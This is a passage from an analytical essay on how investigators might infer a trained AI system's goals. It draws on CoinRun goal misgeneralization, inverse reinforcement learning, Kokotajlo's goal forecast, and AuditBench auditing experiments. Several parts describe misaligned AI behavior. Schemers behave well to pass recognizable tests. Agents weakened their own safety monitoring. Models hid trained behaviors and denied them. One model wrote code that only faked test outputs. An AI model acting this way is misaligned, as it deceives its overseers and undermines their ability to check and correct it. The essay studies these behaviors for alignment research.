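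Someone who saw only the training could have supposed that the agent was trying to reach the coin, trying to reach the end wall, or simply moving right.

| Setting | Seeks the coin | Seeks the end wall | Moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the far end (training) | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
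| End wall that the agent can pass through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall |

Ranking these hypotheses by how well they explain the training gets nowhere. In Bayesian terms:

odds afterward = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator initially thinks the goal is three times as likely to be the coin as moving right. If both hypotheses give success on a training level a probability of 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the odds are still three to one after a million levels.

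Moving the coin helps, though a single level may not show much, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. According to the paper, it is plausible that the trained agent was only better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Suppose an agent that isn't seeking the coin gets it 55.5 percent of the time, and one that is seeking it gets it 95 percent of the time (an invented figure). Getting the coin once then favors the coin hypothesis by only 0.95 ÷ 0.555 ≈ 1.7 to one, while missing it once counts against the hypothesis by 0.445 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 9 to one.

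Moving the coin cannot show whether the agent is seeking the end wall or just moving right, so Langosco and colleagues also tried an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the wall hypothesis was right about part of the system. This kind of agent has an "actor," which chooses the moves, and a "critic," which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, so a question about "the agent's goal" may not have a single answer.

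These tests can only decide between goals that somebody has listed. An agent whose goal was to get as far as possible from its starting point would also have passed the coin and gone through the wall, because CoinRun agents start at the left. An investigator could distinguish this goal from moving right by starting the agent at the right-hand end, but she would have little reason to try that before thinking of the hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain the behavior, but say that one plausible alternative to the coin is enough for their purpose, which was to show that a capable agent can pursue something its developers did not intend. An investigator who has to predict what the agent will do next needs more than one plausible alternative.

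Developers can also include training situations in which the goals lead to different behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But developers will do this deliberately only for a confusion they have foreseen.

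### What each reading tells an investigator to do

The CoinRun researchers were not trying to apply Peirce, so using the readings of abduction to guide this kind of work takes some extrapolation.

On the generative reading, the investigator should put her effort into thinking of more goals the system might have. This is good advice when she has only three candidates, but the reading includes no method for finding others. Peirce's evolutionary reasons for trusting people's guesses are also weak here, since they concern guesses about physical forces and other people, not neural networks.

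Research on how people guess one another's goals suggests what the investigator lacks. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to guess which word someone was spelling with a stack of lettered blocks. The blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario, and the participants had no list to choose from. The model that best matched their guesses used the statistics of English to complete the partial words formed by the blocks, then dropped any word that a sensible player would not be spelling that way. For example, someone who sees "ink" may think of "pink" but reject it if the player has put a T on top of the P.

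The model came closest to people's guesses when it kept only two samples at a time. Its overlap with people's answers was 0.33 to 0.36, slightly higher than the 0.31 for a model that considered every possible word. The result still makes sense, because people can manage with a few guesses when they know which letters usually go together, just as they know that someone who boils a kettle may be making tea. An investigator has no such familiarity with what trained networks pursue, and her familiarity with people may mislead her into assuming that a network playing CoinRun is pursuing the coin, as a person would.

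Human guesses about a system's goals may work better for language models, which learn first from human writing. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, suggests that future systems might take their goals from science-fiction stereotypes about AI, but he says it is an open question whether later reinforcement learning would override those goals.

The pursuit reading is a clearer guide. The investigator should order her tests by economy, and she would probably move the coin first, because this is a small change to the level and separates the coin from both other goals at once.

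Peirce's economy needs an addition here, however. Penzias and Wilson lost little but time while they were testing the wrong explanations of their noise, whereas an AI system with a harmful goal could do damage in the meantime. Suppose that a goal hypothesis has probability p, that its test takes time c, and that a system with this goal does damage at a rate h until the test reveals it. The investigator can work out the best order, as before, by asking when it pays to swap two neighboring tests. She should start with the highest value of

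p × h ÷ c

Suppose a nearly harmless goal has p = 0.6, h = 1 and c = 2, and a dangerous one has p = 0.05, h = 100 and c = 5. If she considers only probability and cost (p/c), the nearly harmless goal comes first, with 0.3 against 0.01. If she also includes the damage (ph/c), the dangerous goal comes first, with 1 against 0.3.

Under inference to the best explanation (IBE), the investigator believes the goal hypothesis that best explains what she has seen. After the CoinRun training, that might well have been the coin, a simple goal that explains why the agent scored so well. But what matters is how easily the network can learn a goal, which may differ from how simple the goal seems to a person. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal partly because these can be easier to learn. Kokotajlo says that predicting which concepts a network will learn as goals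 is "more an art than a science." Until such predictions improve, an investigator's sense of simplicity is poor evidence about a network's goal.

She can't avoid forming beliefs, because someone eventually has to decide whether the system is safe to use. But she can decline to believe the best explanation she has. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The company suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation." On the textbook version of IBE, over-persistence could have been accepted simply because nobody had offered a better explanation. OpenAI instead treated it much as Peirce would have, as a suspicion to investigate. The company also said it was developing tests for a different possibility,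 that its models tend to evade monitoring.

The two-stage reading gives the most complete plan because it combines the generative and pursuit readings. If no proposed goal survives the tests, the investigator goes back to thinking of more. The plan is sensible, but its first step depends on insight, the part of Peirce's theory that seems least likely to work on artificial minds, so the investigator would need another source of candidates.

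### Where the candidates come from

One possible source is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from a system's behavior to a reward function that would account for it. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied it to two small language models that they had trained to avoid toxic language. They assumed that the reward for an output o has the form

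R(o) = w · φ(o)

where φ(o) is a list of numbers describing the output and w is a list of weights. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt, a non-toxic one from the trained model and a toxic one from the original, and adjusted the weights so that the non-toxic answer scored higher. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85 percent accuracy.

This is a good way to recover the details of a goal when the investigator already knows roughly what it is. Joselowitz and colleagues knew that the goal concerned toxicity and had sorted the answers accordingly. Pairs like these would hardly have revealed that a model had also learned to flatter its users. The features in φ are, in their words, "chosen by the practitioner," so the method searches a family of rewards that somebody has fixed in advance. Joselowitz and colleagues wanted features with clear meanings, but they used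 a language model's internal representation of the text, whose individual numbers usually have no obvious meaning to a person, so someone would still have to work out what goal the weights describe.

Inverse reinforcement learning also cannot always identify a reward. Langosco and colleagues describe two reasons, which they take from Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. First, some different rewards always call for the same behavior. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best course of action the same. This ambiguity is harmless. Second, two rewards can call for different behavior in situations the observer has not seen, which is the problem in CoinRun.

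*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) searches a much wider family of reward functions. A language model writes candidates as code, within an evolutionary search for code that accounts for an expert's behavior. Code can express a goal that nobody has listed, so this method comes closer to generating hypotheses mechanically than a search over a fixed set of features does. But a candidate's success still depends on how well it fits the expert's behavior. If the expert were the CoinRun agent during training, code that rewards reaching the coin and code that rewards moving right would fit equally well.

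People have also written lists of possible goals. Kokotajlo's forecast, which he wrote for the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, concerns an imagined future system called Agent-3. He considers six possibilities:

- the goals in the developers' written specification
- the goals that the developers actually intended
- an unintended version of either of these
- reward itself, or scoring well on whatever the training measures
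- proxies that went along with reward in training, including things that are useful for many purposes, such as knowledge and power
- other goals

Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely the kinds of goals on a list were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behavior. For reward, their estimates were 50, 5 and 20 percent. They had the same list and much the same arguments, so a tenfold disagreement suggests that arguments alone don't rank goals very reliably.

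For "other goals," they gave 50, 90 and 50 percent, so all three thought it at least as likely as not that something outside the five main categories would matter. These figures don't measure the chance that the list is incomplete, because several kinds of goal can feature at once, and Kokotajlo describes some of the possibilities under this heading, such as moral views that a system reaches by its own reasoning. An investigator can give the category "other goals" a probability but can't derive a definite prediction from it, as with "none of the above" in IBE.

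Even a very small system can have a goal that is easy to leave off a list. Kokotajlo discusses a network that learned to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right area during training. He says it seems to have learned to go to the top right corner and then go for the cheese. A list with only "the cheese" and "the corner" would have missed this combined goal, though each entry would have been partly right.

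*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, comes closest to giving a method. It starts from the idea that training strengthens whatever patterns inside a system led to high-scoring behavior. The investigator draws a graph of the causes and effects of being strengthened in this way, and then asks of each item on the graph whether a system that sought it would have done well in training. The post finds three families of motivation that would do as well as possible:

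- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- **Schemers** want something that being selected would help them get later. For example, a system that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would behave well in training in order to gain influence afterward.
- **Kludges** are combinations of narrower motivations that together produce high-scoring behavior.

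In Paavola's terms, this is a strategic rule for abduction, since it guides where the investigator looks for hypotheses. It would have worked fairly well for CoinRun. Moving right leads to the wall, where the coin is, and the coin leads to reward, so drawing a graph would have led an investigator to all three of the original goals and to reward itself. The graph would have included running away from the starting point only if someone had thought to draw that too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up, describes the three families as "central but non-exhaustive." A commenter on the original post objected that companies also shape their models with written descriptions of how to behave, and that this does not fit the graph well. The author replied that the graph could include this as another, perhaps complicated, way of selecting motivations.

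The families would all look alike in training, but some tests could separate them. For example, developers could credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants reward would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train the tendency out of it, while one that wants influence after training would try to hide its goal. Economy may not be enough to guide testing, however, because Peirce's rules assume that the thing being tested does not care about the result. A schemer has a reason to pass any test it recognizes, so a test that takes little effort but is easy to recognize may reveal very little.

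### Searching for hidden behavior without a list

Researchers have also measured how well investigators do when they have to think of the candidate hypotheses themselves. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four human teams examined a model that its trainers had secretly given the objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, and three of the teams found that objective. This is encouraging, but four teams and one model are a small sample, and the teams could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

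In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could run the exercise thousands of times. They gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or withholding information to discourage users from harming animals. They used two ways of instilling each behavior and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses at the behavior without a list of options. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

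The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best of the extra tools. That tool used a second model to write many varied text openings, which the model under investigation then continued. Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model under investigation. For the hardest type of training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

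With the best tool, the agent must have thought of the right behavior in at least the 58 percent of runs that succeeded. In some of the other runs, it may have thought of the behavior and then left it out, but it had ten guesses, so it could rank the behavior badly and still include it. Most failures therefore probably happened because the agent didn't find the evidence or didn't think of the hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly found that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right one from a large space of possibilities is hard.

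If so, an investigator who follows the pursuit reading or IBE will concentrate on the easier part of the work. The evidence is limited, though, because most of the 14 behaviors are habits, such as getting peppier as a conversation goes on, and knowing a system's habits is not the same as knowing its goals. A habit is also easy to check once someone has thought of it, while checking whether a system is a schemer could be harder than thinking of the possibility. And Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model, so a stronger investigator might have done better.

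Giving the agent ready-made suggestions had mixed effects. In some runs, it could read summaries of the conversations in which Petri, an automated auditing program, had found the model's behavior most worrying or strange. The agent then recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but noticed the behavior about animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Overall success fell slightly, to 30.9 percent. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that other agents almost never raised. A written list of possible AI goals could affect a human investigator in the same way, leading her to consider goals she might otherwise have missed but perhaps also to stop looking for goals that aren't on it.

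### How much behavior can settle

A better investigator would still face a limit if behavior were her only evidence. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer can infer about a system's choices in a new environment. They first make the generous assumptions that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximize and that the system is right about the effects of its decisions in training.

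Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient. In training, two of the five kinds have a particular blood pressure level, and among these, A works for both kinds and B for only one. The system will now treat people who take a second drug that puts everyone at that level. Nothing in the training shows how the other three kinds of patient would respond, so the system could believe anything about them. If it believes that A would work for all three and B for none, it expects A to do better by

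(2 + 3 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8

If it believes the opposite, the difference is

(2 − 1 − 3) ÷ 5 = −0.4

and it will prefer B. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so she cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

In general, she can rule out B only if A would look better even on the least favorable beliefs. When she knows nothing else about the patient, this requires

a > b + (1 − s)

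The share of training patients who were already at the new blood pressure level is s. Of all patients, a is the share who were at that level and for whom A worked, and b is the same share for B. In the example, she can't rule out B, because 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6. If nine patients in ten had already been at that level, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, she could have ruled out B, since 0.8 is greater than 0.3 + 0.1. The more the new environment resembles the training, the more she can predict. If she knows that something will change but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that she can't rule out any decision, whatever she has observed.

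They then drop the assumption that the observer knows the goal. The system might have learned to maximize its own measure of health instead of the one its developers recorded. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two measures are related, she can infer nothing about the system's choices in a new environment. If she assumes that the system's measure agrees at least 90 percent of the time when the developers' measure shows a healthy patient, she can infer something. The lowest possible value for A's advantage over B is then −0.64, compared with −0.4 when she knew the goal and −1 if she assumed nothing.

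That assumption is a rough hypothesis about the system's goal, and the observer has to supply it. Once she has one, testing the system in more environments narrows the possibilities further, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The bounds therefore support testing, but they also show how little an observer can learn about a system's goal from its behavior before someone proposes what that goal might be.

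An investigator may have other evidence from studying how developers trained the system or looking inside the network. But she still has to recognize which hypothesis the evidence suggests. One AuditBench model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that did nothing except produce the expected test results. A tool that reads a network's internal activity found a directly relevant feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications." But the investigating agents asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.
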